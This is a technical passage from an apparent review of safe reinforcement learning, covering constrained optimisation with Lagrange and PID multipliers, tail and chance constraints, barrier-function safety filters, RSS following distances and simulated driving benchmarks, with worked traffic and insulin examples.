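CPO needs a lot of computation at each update, and its approximations can reduce performance, according to Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Other methods first improve the policy and then adjust it to meet the constraint, which also takes extra computation. Much of the later work has instead tried to stabilise the simpler primal-dual method.

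*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the instability in terms of control engineering. The usual multiplier is a running sum of past excesses over the limit, which engineers call integral control. The sum is still low when the cost first rises and stays high after the cost has fallen, so the policy swings between breaking the limit and being too cautious. Stooke and colleagues added one term that responds to the present excess and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. The three terms together are called PID control, which engineers use to steady many industrial machines.

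The method set a record on Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks, but later results are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning. *CSPO* (2026) points out that the extra terms add settings to tune.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a component that estimates how the changing policy and random noise are disturbing the measured harm, and uses that estimate to correct the multiplier. It also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target that starts at the policy's current level of harm and gradually tightens. In simulated benchmarks, the method reduced the rate of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%. The moving target deliberately allows violations early in training, which would harm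 patients if the system were trained on them rather than in a simulator.

### Limits on averages, probabilities, tails and states

At the junction a trip has a cost of either 0 or 1, so the expected cost is the probability of a collision. Insulin dosing is different because harm can accumulate. We can compare three invented policies, measuring cost as the number of minutes per day that a patient's glucose is too low. The steady policy causes 15 minutes every day. The uneven policy causes 300 minutes on 5% of days and none on the others. The rare-disaster policy causes 10 minutes on most days but 600 minutes on 0.5% of them.

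| Type of limit | Requirement | Steady | Uneven | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Average of at most 15 minutes a day | Meets (15) | Meets (15) | Meets (about 13) |
| Probability (chance constraint) | More than 60 minutes on at most 1% of days | Meets (0%) | Fails (5%) | Meets (0.5%) |
| Tail (CVaR of cost) | Average of at most 60 minutes over the worst 1% of days | Meets (15) | Fails (300) | Fails (305) |
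| Every state | Glucose never too low | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The expectation limit does not distinguish between the three policies. The chance constraint limits how often bad days occur but not how severe the rarest ones are. A tail limit restricts both. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) notes that any policy that meets the tail limit also meets the chance constraint with the same threshold.

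Stricter limits are harder to train on because, as with a small tail in a CVaR objective, few episodes carry information about them. Tangri and Calliess avoid this by using the mean μ and the variance σ² of the cost over all episodes. By Cantelli's inequality, the cost exceeds a level ℓ with probability at most ε whenever μ ≤ ℓ and

(1/ε − 1) · σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)²

Of the methods tested in simulation, only theirs reliably met the chance constraint in all three environments. However, the condition rejects many acceptable policies. If the daily total has a mean of 15 minutes and may exceed 60 minutes with a probability of at most 1%, the condition requires a standard deviation below about 4.5 minutes. A policy whose daily total varied more than that would fail even if the total never exceeded 60 minutes.

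Results for a simulated car in *Saute RL* show that an agent can have a low mean cost and still have high costs in its worst episodes. During training, an agent without constraints had a mean cost of 19.88, and its worst 1% of episodes each had a cost of at least 68. CPO lowered the mean to 16.75, but the cost in its worst 1% was at least 73. An agent trained with CVaR had a mean of 1.02, but its worst 1% still had costs of at least 39. The paper's method adds the unspent part of the cost budget to the state, so that the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. Its mean was 0.22, and at least 99% of its episodes had no cost. Its task score was only about 5% below the unconstrained agent's.

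A limit on every state rules out danger at each moment. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) gives the example of a car that must keep a safe distance at all times, because a good average distance does not prevent a collision in a single time step. A single multiplier suits this kind of limit badly because it penalises harm at the same rate in every state, which can make the agent too cautious on an empty road and too bold at a crowded junction.

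Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a second network that sets a separate multiplier for each state. Such networks are even less stable than single multipliers. They can assign high multipliers to safe states near a hazard, or lose the high multiplier for a hazard that the agent has stopped visiting. To stabilise the network, Zhang, Yang and colleagues add a penalty that responds immediately to violations and train the network towards a calculated target multiplier. Their theory assumes that each action has only one possible result. In real traffic, another driver can always do something unexpected, so a policy that is safe in every possible case may not exist.

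Lin and colleagues account for randomness by training an emergency controller to maximise the long-run probability of staying in safe states, assuming the regular controller takes the worst available action. But they still assume that some emergency policy can meet the safety requirement.

### Is a constraint only a tuned penalty?

Step 2 of primal-dual training subtracts a penalty from the reward. A sceptic could therefore argue that the constraint adds nothing, since developers could reach the same policy by finding the right penalty through trial and error.

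Duality theory partly supports this view. For any non-negative penalty weight λ, the best achievable Lagrangian score is at least as high as the best return possible within the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this score, and the duality gap is any difference that remains. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and at least one policy satisfies every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). Penalties and limits therefore give the same set of trade-offs between return and expected harm. With neural networks a gap can remain, but it shrinks as the network can approximate any policy more closely.

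At the junction, A's Lagrangian score is 8.99 − 0.0005λ and B's is 8 + 0.0005λ. The larger of the two scores is smallest at λ = 990, where both equal 8.495. This is also the return of the equal mixture, so the gap is zero. If the agent had to use the same policy on every trip, its best permitted choice would be B, with a return of 8, and the gap would be 0.495. Paternain and colleagues rely on the same kind of mixing in their proof. Between any two policies there is another with an intermediate return and cost.

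A limit still has practical advantages because it has the same units as the harm and keeps its meaning when the reward changes. Suppose that the developers add 0.5 to the reward for each trip made with policy A because A saves time, which raises A's average return to 9.49. With a fixed penalty of 990, the agent would choose A every time and cause twice the permitted number of collisions. Under the limit, retraining would raise the penalty to 1,490, and the agent would still use A on only half its trips.

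Finding a good penalty can also take many training runs. When Achiam and colleagues trained the four-legged robot with a fixed penalty of 1, it earned a high reward but incurred an enormous cost. With a penalty of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes a network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. Finding the right penalty took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet that requirement in one.

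Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit improves accountability, because raising it is a visible decision that others can question. Lowering a penalty has the same effect as raising the limit but can pass for routine tuning. A hospital or a transport regulator can check a collision rate of 0.05% against records but can do little with a penalty of 990.

The equivalence also fails when developers need a single finished policy, because the right penalty weight, which the theorem guarantees exists, does not determine the right policy. At the junction, A scores best at every fixed weight below 990 and B at every weight above it. At exactly 990, A, B and all mixtures of them score the same, so the agent has no reason to choose the equal mixture.

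*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much as possible in another. Depending on the weights on the requirements, the best policy either stays in one of the required places permanently or neglects at least one of them. Primal-dual training switches between these policies indefinitely. It satisfies the requirements on average over time, but developers who stop it and keep the latest policy may get one that violates them. In the junction example, they would get either A, which has twice the permitted collision rate, or B, which is more cautious than necessary.

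One solution is to store the policies from many rounds and pick one at random for each episode, but this is impractical with large networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train a policy that takes the current multiplier as an input, and they keep updating the multiplier while the system is in use. They prove that the constraints hold in the long run. This approach would be hard to justify on a road. At the limit of 0.05%, one collision raises the multiplier about 2,000 times as much as a safe trip lowers it, so the car would drive cautiously after a collision and return to policy A after enough safe trips.

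Damping sometimes helps training settle. Ramirez and colleagues constructed a small problem in which every fixed penalty leads to a solution that either breaks the limit or stays further within it than necessary, which greatly reduces performance. They found the correct solution at every limit they tested when they used a multiplier with a strong enough proportional term to damp it.

A penalty can also reproduce the mixture if it applies only to cost above the limit. With a penalty of 2,000 per unit of excess, moving one more trip in a hundred from B to A would add 0.0099 to the return but incur a penalty of 0.02, so the equal mixture remains the best choice. Any penalty above 990 gives the same result. But developers have to write the limit into such a penalty, which makes it a constraint in another form. Hazra and colleagues object that these penalties apply only after a violation, and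 instead use a curve that also rewards the agent for staying below the limit. They warn that if this reward is too large, the policy becomes so cautious that it never reaches its goal.

### What the guarantees assume

All these methods depend on accurate cost estimates. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, explain that training tends to favour actions whose cost the critic has underestimated, which leads to unsafe policies when the agent learns from stored experience. They counter this by discarding the critic's lowest cost predictions. Their limit on cost during exploration still assumes accurate estimates, and they acknowledge that it is ineffective early in training, when the critic has little data. Tangri and Calliess note that both CPO's bound and their own method leave out estimation error. Testing is also slow,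 because showing with 95% confidence that a car meets the 0.05% limit takes about 6,000 trips without a collision.

The limit must also be achievable. If every policy sometimes collides and the developers set the limit at zero, the multiplier keeps rising and training never finds a solution. Even if one policy could reach zero, the theorem by Paternain and colleagues would not apply, because it requires a policy whose expected harm is strictly below the limit.

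According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), most CMDP algorithms are safe only once training has converged. The paper's method aims to keep the expected cost within the limit in every training episode. It draws many plausible models of how the system behaves and requires the policy to meet the limit in all of them. The proof assumes a known bound on the error of the initial model and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. For a new drug or an unfamiliar city, developers may have neither. Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only expected cost, so individual episodes can still cause harm.

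Finally, distribution shift can invalidate the guarantees, as even Ramirez and colleagues accept. If heavier traffic doubled policy A's collision rate, the equal mixture would collide on 0.1% of trips, twice the limit, and there would no longer be a multiplier to adjust. Developers can require the limit to hold across a range of possible environments, but this can create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is zero when the transition probabilities are known exactly, but not when they may lie anywhere within a range. In such cases, even the best multiplier can give the wrong value for the return achievable within the limit.

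## Checking each action before it is carried out

A limit on expected harm can correct the policy only during training, but a runtime filter keeps checking each action afterwards. The filter can also be designed to a stricter standard. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) still permits rare catastrophic failures, and requires a failure probability of exactly zero.

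### The nearest permitted action

Many filters solve a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² over all actions u, subject to a safety condition and the physical limits on u

Here u_policy is the proposal, such as an acceleration and a steering angle. If the safety condition is linear in u, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Li and colleagues' filter at the junction takes about 10 milliseconds per decision. When the proposal already meets the conditions, the filter passes it through unchanged.

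The safety condition often comes from a control barrier function, a method that Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed with cars in mind. Engineers choose a function h that is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The states where h is at least zero form the safe set. In its simplest form, the condition is:

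rate of change of h ≥ −k·h, for some k > 0

Far from the edge of the safe set, h is large and the system may approach the edge quickly. It must approach more slowly as it gets closer, and at the edge h must not decrease. h therefore always stays at or above its starting value times e^(−kt). If the system starts in the safe set, this bound is never negative, so the system stays in the set.

Ames and colleagues apply this to cruise control, with a rule that the car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. If D is the gap in metres, v the car's speed and w the speed of the car in front, then h = D − 1.8v. The condition becomes a limit on the acceleration a:

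a ≤ [(w − v) + k(D − 1.8v)] / 1.8

Suppose k is 0.5 and the car is travelling at 20 m/s behind another travelling at 15 m/s. At a gap of 46 m the acceleration limit is zero, so if the policy's action would speed the car up, the filter holds the speed steady instead. At 40 m the car must brake at 1.7 m/s² or more.

This rule works because braking changes v, and therefore h, immediately. A rule about distance alone is harder to enforce, since braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. Li and colleagues use a "high-order" barrier function, which also limits how fast the distance can shrink.

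### Masking, projection and switching to a backup

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) groups filters by how they change the action. Suppose an insulin policy would otherwise give 3 units, but the safety check permits at most 1. Masking removes doses above 1 unit from the policy's options before it chooses. Projection moves the policy's choice to the nearest permitted dose, 1 unit, as the quadratic program does. Replacement substitutes either a random permitted action or the output of a backup controller, which might give no insulin.

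Masking is simplest when the list of actions is short. Projection requires a meaningful distance between actions, which may not exist between different drugs. Replacement with a backup requires the least computation, because the program checks only the proposed action instead of finding every permitted one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the term "shield" into reinforcement learning. Developers first write the safety rule in a formal language, for example that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds after opening. A program then solves a game played on a simplified model of the environment. The environment makes a move, the system replies, and the system loses if it ever breaks the rule. The solution identifies the states from which the system can always avoid losing, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out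 of them.

This makes the shield account for the later consequences of each action. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car driving towards a cliff has to brake long before the edge. A filter that checked only whether the next step would take the car over the edge would act too late. However, the simplified model must allow for everything the real environment might do.

Solving such a game for a real car in traffic usually takes too much computation. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three methods that start instead from a known backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop in an emergency. One of them, model predictive shielding, simulates one step of the policy followed by the backup manoeuvre. If the simulated car stays safe and ends in a state where it can remain safe, the filter allows the step. Otherwise, it switches to the backup manoeuvre.

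This method can block safe actions because it evaluates the policy by what would happen if the backup interrupted it. Suppose a car is waiting at the junction and a wide gap opens. Moving forward for one step and then braking would leave the car's nose in the path of the next van, so the filter blocks the move, even though driving straight across would be safe. A second method, called gatekeeper, also checks later switching times. It could find that the car can drive across for three seconds and then stop on the far side. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act wherever model predictive shielding does, and it may do so in other states too. The third method, the backup control barrier function, uses the emergency manoeuvre only to define the safe set and then solves a quadratic program.

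### A provable following distance

No filter can guarantee that a car will never be in a collision, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if the cars beside it steer into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore set the narrower goal that the car should never cause an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" into formulas. They wanted a proof because, by their estimate, testing would take about 30 billion miles of driving to support a claim of one fatality per billion hours.

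The minimum following distance comes from a worst case in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating:

1. During its response time ρ, the car behind accelerates by up to a. It covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
2. It then brakes by at least b_own, and covers at most a further (v + aρ)²/(2b_own) before it stops.
3. The car in front brakes by at most b_lead, and covers at least w²/(2b_lead).
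4. The gap must be at least the difference between these distances:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_own) − w²/(2b_lead), or zero if this is negative

Suppose that both cars are doing 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s and the car behind may accelerate by 2 m/s² during it. If its own braking is at least 4 m/s² and the braking of the car in front is at most 8 m/s², then d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 m. Other assumptions about braking give very different distances:

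| Own braking, at least | Braking of the car in front, at most | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 9.8 m/s² (1 g) | 45.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | No limit (it stops instantly) | 65.4 m |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 8 m/s² | 205.8 m |

Raising the assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly halves the gap and lets more traffic through. But if the brakes are wet or worn and deliver only 4 m/s², a car that keeps a gap of 22 m will hit the stopped car in front at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). The formula's safety therefore depends on the values developers choose, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should help to set them.

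When the gap becomes too small, RSS also requires the car to brake by at least b_own after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The cars cannot collide unless the gap first becomes unsafe. At that moment they are at the minimum gap, which by definition leaves enough room for the required response. Afterwards the car is either at a safe gap or stationary, and the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms with a computer-checked proof that no collisions occur for motion along the lane.

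The formula compares only the points where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision on the way. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) noticed that this can happen when the car behind has the better brakes. In the example, if the car behind brakes at 8 m/s² and the car in front at 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the car behind needs a gap of about 1.9 m, because the car in front slows down while the car behind is still reacting. The original proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the car behind has the weaker brakes, so Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for it.

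### What has to be true

The usual theorem guarantees that a filter keeps the system within the safe set, provided that the model and sensing are correct and a permitted action exists at every step.

Krasowski and colleagues write that the model may be simple, but it must cover every disturbance and uncertainty that matters for safety. Without such a model, provable methods do not apply. Li and colleagues' filter assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity over the prediction period, which is false when a driver brakes suddenly. To reduce such errors, they use a small network to predict the error in the barrier function's forecasts, but they trained it on random driving in the simulator. The problem is harder in medicine, because no equation predicts a patient's response to insulin as reliably as mechanics predicts a braking distance.

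Even a car's mechanics are uncertain in practice. Koopman and colleagues list overheated brakes, low tyre tread, steep slopes and tight bends, where steering uses some of the grip needed for braking. Sensors add more uncertainty, since a run of bad readings could always cause a crash.

The third condition can fail even when the model and the sensors are perfect. In the cruise-control example, suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the car 37 m ahead has stopped. The 1.8-second rule still holds, with a metre to spare, but the barrier condition requires braking of about 10.8 m/s², more than most cars can manage, so the quadratic program has no solution. Ames and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when their first controller exceeded normal comfort limits on acceleration and braking. They redesigned the barrier function to account for the available braking, so that the car starts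 to slow earlier.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find such conflicts in advance, but only for systems with linear equations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may have no feasible action within the car's physical limits, and leave the problem to future work.

Safety rules can also conflict. In RSS, each nearby car can impose a maximum acceleration, and obeying the lowest maximum satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would no longer work if a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

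Programmers often add slack so that the filter always returns an action, even when none meets the safety condition. Slack lets the filter violate the condition in exchange for a penalty, so safety is no longer guaranteed. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) adds that the use of slack does not prove that no safe action existed. If the penalty is too low, the filter may violate the condition just to stay closer to the action the policy proposed.

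### The cost of caution

A cautious filter can stop the system from doing its job. With fixed safety margins, Li and colleagues' simulated car froze on more than 80% of trips. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. Some insulin pumps on the market suspend delivery when glucose is low, but a patient with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin for too long can develop ketoacidosis, which can be fatal.

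The choice of backup therefore matters as much as the check that triggers it. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares safety responses for a robot carrying a load near battery terminals. The robot completed substantially more tasks when it retreated from the hazard than when it held still. Making the smallest correction left considerably more danger than retreating and did not measurably improve task success. The smallest correction tends to leave the action at the edge of what is permitted, where a small error in the model does the most harm.

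One way to reduce unnecessary caution is to vary the safety margin with driving conditions. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing these conditions into narrow categories, such as a dry, flat road, and proving safety separately for each. The car would then not have to allow for ice when the road is dry. However, it may still identify the wrong category.

Li and colleagues vary their filter's margin with the policy's uncertainty and say that this preserves the safety guarantee. But at the edge of the safe set, the loosened condition can allow h to fall further, which the original condition forbids, so the original proof no longer applies. Leaving the safe set does not necessarily mean a collision, because the set includes a buffer around each vehicle.

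A filter can also take future corrections into account. The usual quadratic program makes the smallest correction now, even if this leads to larger ones later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) trains a network to predict the total correction still to come, and about halved the average intervention in simulated collision avoidance. The filter still enforces the original barrier condition, so an error in the network can make corrections larger than necessary but cannot weaken the safety guarantee.

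Another approach is to train the policy with the filter in place. A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing the same unsafe action, so that the system jerks between that action and the correction. The filter can also push a robot into situations missing from its training data. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this problem by collecting more varied demonstrations.

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment during training. They prove that a policy trained this way can do as well as the best policy that never fails, provided it runs behind the same filter when deployed. The theorem requires a perfect filter, one that blocks every action that could lead to failure and no others. Real filters usually block some safe actions too, and the policy cannot benefit from those actions however long it trains.

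Training with the filter can also leave the policy dependent on it. In Oh and colleagues' setup, an unsafe proposal earns the same reward as the action that replaces it. Training therefore does not discourage unsafe proposals, and the policy may be dangerous if the filter fails. Krasowski and colleagues tried deducting reward each time the filter intervened, which improved training in their experiments and encourages the policy to propose safe actions itself.

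### Filters that share the policy's errors

A fixed formula such as RSS does not depend on the policy's network. But like the fixed glucose rule in the diabetes study, it can fail at the same time as the policy if both rely on the same sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for at least two independent sensing systems that can detect each object. This helps as long as the same conditions, such as heavy rain, do not cause both systems to fail.

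A fixed formula can also give an unsafe result if it uses a learned estimate that is wrong. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers an RSS filter that relies on a trained model to estimate the road's grip under the car in front. If the estimate is too low, the filter underestimates how hard that car can brake and allows too small a gap. In the example, assuming maximum braking of 5 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² would reduce the minimum gap from 40.4 m to 25.4 m. A policy that used the same estimate would also tend to follow too closely.

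A learned filter is even less independent if the policy trains with it. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), one network estimates whether an action is safe and another supplies the backup. The filter searches for a nearby action that the first network rates as safe, and uses the backup if it finds none. The policy learns to avoid unnecessary interventions, but it may also learn to exploit cases where the first network wrongly rates an action as safe.

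A record of no violations with the filter running does not show whether the policy itself is safe. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) proposes counting violations in the policy's proposals before correction, measuring how much the filter changes them, and repeating the test with the filter off. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000, independently of the policy's errors. A policy that makes a dangerous proposal on one trip in ten would then cause harm on about one trip in 10,000, and a policy that does so on one trip in 1,000 would cause harm on about one in a million. A test of 1,000 trips with the filter on would probably show no harm from either policy, but with the filter off it would show about 100 harmful trips for the first and about one for the second.

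## Experiments in simulated traffic

In a simulator, researchers can test two versions of a system that differ in only one part in the same traffic, thousands of times, without injuring anyone.

### A combined system at a junction

In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested their system, RUDC, which combines a CVaR objective, an ensemble of five critics and a barrier-function filter. They used Highway-Env, a traffic simulator, to compare it with agents that had other safety measures or none. In the standard test, the car crosses a junction of four-lane roads with 20 vehicles per kilometre. In the dense test, it makes left turns across traffic at 30 vehicles per kilometre.

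The violation rate is the share of trips that end in a collision or a breach of traffic rules. A trip counts as stalled if the car runs out of time without making enough progress. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| System | Violations, standard test | Violations, dense test | Stalled, standard test | Completed, standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 21.1% ± 10.7 | 35.3% ± 15.8 | 3.5% | 75.4% |
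| Distributional critic | 14.6% ± 5.3 | 21.6% ± 8.1 | 4.6% | 80.8% |
| Lagrangian constraint | 12.4% ± 1.4 | 23.1% ± 3.8 | 13.1% | 74.5% |
| Linearised filter | 22.5% ± 14.5 | 36.1% ± 19.8 | 0.2% | 77.3% |
| Recovery policy | 15.0% ± 1.9 | 15.8% ± 4.1 | 42.0% | 43.0% |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 11.5% ± 3.8 | 16.5% ± 6.3 | 0.0% | 88.5% |
| RUDC | 4.5% ± 0.2 | 7.9% ± 1.6 | 3.2% | 92.3% |

RUDC had the lowest violation rate in both tests, nearly four-fifths below that of the agent with no safety measure. The linearised filter did no better than that agent, which Li and colleagues attribute to the filter's straight-line approximation of the danger. The recovery policy takes over whenever the estimated risk passes a fixed threshold, and it left the car stalled on 42% of trips.

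Li and colleagues trained each system only three times, and the results varied widely between runs. The unprotected agent's results had a standard deviation of 10.7 points, so their average has a standard error of about 6 points. RUDC's lead of 16.6 points is probably real, but three runs are too few to rank the distributional critic, the Lagrangian constraint and the Unrolling Safety Layer, whose rates all lie between 11.5% and 14.6%.

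The constrained agent's cost limit may also have been too high. Li and colleagues set it at 0.2 and gave each collision a cost of 5, which discounting reduces to about 1.8 for a collision ten seconds into the trip. An agent with no other costs could collide at that point on about 11% of trips and still meet the limit. A smaller cost for driving close to other vehicles makes the limit somewhat stricter. The constrained agent's violation rate of 12.4% is therefore weak evidence against constraints in general, and a fairer comparison would have tried several limits.

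### Which part did the work

Li and colleagues also trained versions of RUDC with parts missing. With the ensemble but neither the CVaR objective nor the filter, the violation rate in the standard test was 15.2%. Adding the CVaR objective lowered it to 10.1%, and adding the filter as well lowered it to 4.5%. In dense traffic the three rates were 28.5%, 15.5% and 7.9%.

In the standard test, about two-thirds of the improvement over the unprotected agent therefore occurs without any filter, but risk aversion explains only part of it. The ensemble alone adds about 6 points, as does a distributional critic, which in its basic form still maximises the average return. Both change how the agent estimates returns without changing how much weight it gives to bad ones. Adding CVaR contributes about 5 points, roughly the spread between runs of the ensemble version.

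In a cleaner test of the objective, Li and colleagues varied only the tail fraction α, from 10% to 100%, where CVaR equals the plain average. The agent committed more violations with the plain average, but with a very small tail it treated ordinary situations as dangerous and froze. The researchers chose 25% as the best compromise. CVaR therefore helped only within a range of α that they had to find by experiment.

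Adjusting the filter's margin to the agent's uncertainty let the car finish its trips, but did not make it less likely to violate a rule or collide. With fixed margins, the car had almost the same violation rate as the full system, 4.6%, but stalled on 86% of trips and completed only 9%. In dense traffic, its violation rate of 3.4% was less than half that of the full system because the car hardly moved.

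The version without a filter also trained without one, so the comparison does not show how the full system's policy, which had a filter throughout training, would drive if the filter failed.

### Constraints in other simulators

In a wider comparison published at a 2023 conference, *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues introduced the SafeRL-Kit toolkit and tested five safety methods on six tasks, including driving. They trained each method with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a run. The benchmark is not independent, because they had invented one of the methods, the Unrolling Safety Layer. This method trains the policy with a penalty for expected harm above a limit, then corrects each action in up to 20 small steps.

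Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, compared several of the same methods in MetaDrive, a simulator that builds random road maps from curves, ramps, roundabouts and junctions. They trained agents on 20 maps and tested them on 20 new ones. The next table shows the change in harm relative to an agent with no safety measure, calculated from the three studies' results.

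| Method | SafeRL-Kit driving task | Hu and colleagues | Li and colleagues, standard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian constraint | −51% | −39% | −41% |
| Constraint with a multiplier for each state | −83% | −78% | −36% |
| Linearised filter | −32% | −15% | +7% |
| Recovery policy | −26% | −7% | −29% |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | −78% | not tested | −45% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies start from different unprotected agents and measure harm differently. The benchmark measures the share of time steps with harm, Hu and colleagues count harmful events per trip, and Li and colleagues count trips that end in a violation. Even so, both types of constraint reduced harm more than the linearised filter or the recovery policy in all three studies. The Unrolling Safety Layer also outperformed the other established safety methods in the test by Li and colleagues,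 who had not invented it.

The filters that gave weak results learn what is dangerous from experience. A filter can do much better when it has an accurate model of the traffic. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Method for Urban Eco-Driving*, He, Li and Wu (2025) added a filter to an agent that drives economically in the simulator SUMO. The filter eliminated all the collisions that occurred with the baseline agents, and the agent used 17.4% less energy than the same learning method without the filter.

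Zhang and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately on a task in which a four-legged robot must obey a speed limit. With both the training penalty and the correction, the robot broke the limit in 0.63% of time steps. The rate was 5.05% with only the penalty and 38.87% with only the correction, compared with 95.34% for an unprotected agent. The correction works well only if the policy already proposes an action close to a safe one.

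Hu and colleagues tested PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with and without a Lagrange multiplier, which is their cleanest test of a single constraint. The multiplier reduced collisions and lane departures from 15.25 to 2.56 per trip, but the share of trips that reached their destination fell from 71% to 63%. Hu and colleagues' own method adds a second constraint, which requires the car's next five states to be safe. It reached the destination on 91% of trips, with 1.31 harmful events per trip.

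Hu and colleagues calculated their spreads from ten repeated groups of test trips, so the spreads don't include variation between training runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* that this variation can be large. They trained the same constrained agent in MetaDrive in two separate sets of runs. In the hardest setting, the rates of very harmful trips differed by 11.5 percentage points between the two sets on the four seeds they shared. A difference of that size between two methods can therefore arise by chance, especially when each method has only a few training runs.

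### Driving through recorded traffic

Some researchers replace computer-generated traffic with recordings from real roads. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, used scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan. They trained agents on 5,000 scenes from each and tested them on another 1,000, with four seeds per method. The MetaDrive simulator replayed the scenes, but the other vehicles could react to the agent.

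All the agents trained under a constraint, and the experiment tested the effect of adding a forecast to the policy's usual observations. A second network produced the forecast by estimating how many steps remained before the car next collided or left the road, looking up to 60 steps ahead. The table shows the results without and with the forecast for five constrained training methods. Each time step in which the car collides or leaves the road adds 2 to the cost.

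| Training method | Cost, Waymo | Success, Waymo | Cost, nuPlan | Success, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO with a PID multiplier | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

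The forecast lowered the cost for four of the five methods on Waymo and three on nuPlan. Only P3O, which penalises harm above the limit, improved on every measure in the table. OnCRPO, which alternates between improving the reward and reducing the cost, benefited on Waymo, but on nuPlan its cost more than doubled and its success rate fell by 18 points. A developer could not have predicted from the Waymo results which methods would benefit on nuPlan.

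Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that many of the differences are statistically significant, but their test compares results across the 1,000 scenes, not across training runs. It can show that two sets of trained agents behave differently, but retraining might produce a different result. The study also has no unconstrained agent, so it cannot measure what the constraints contributed.

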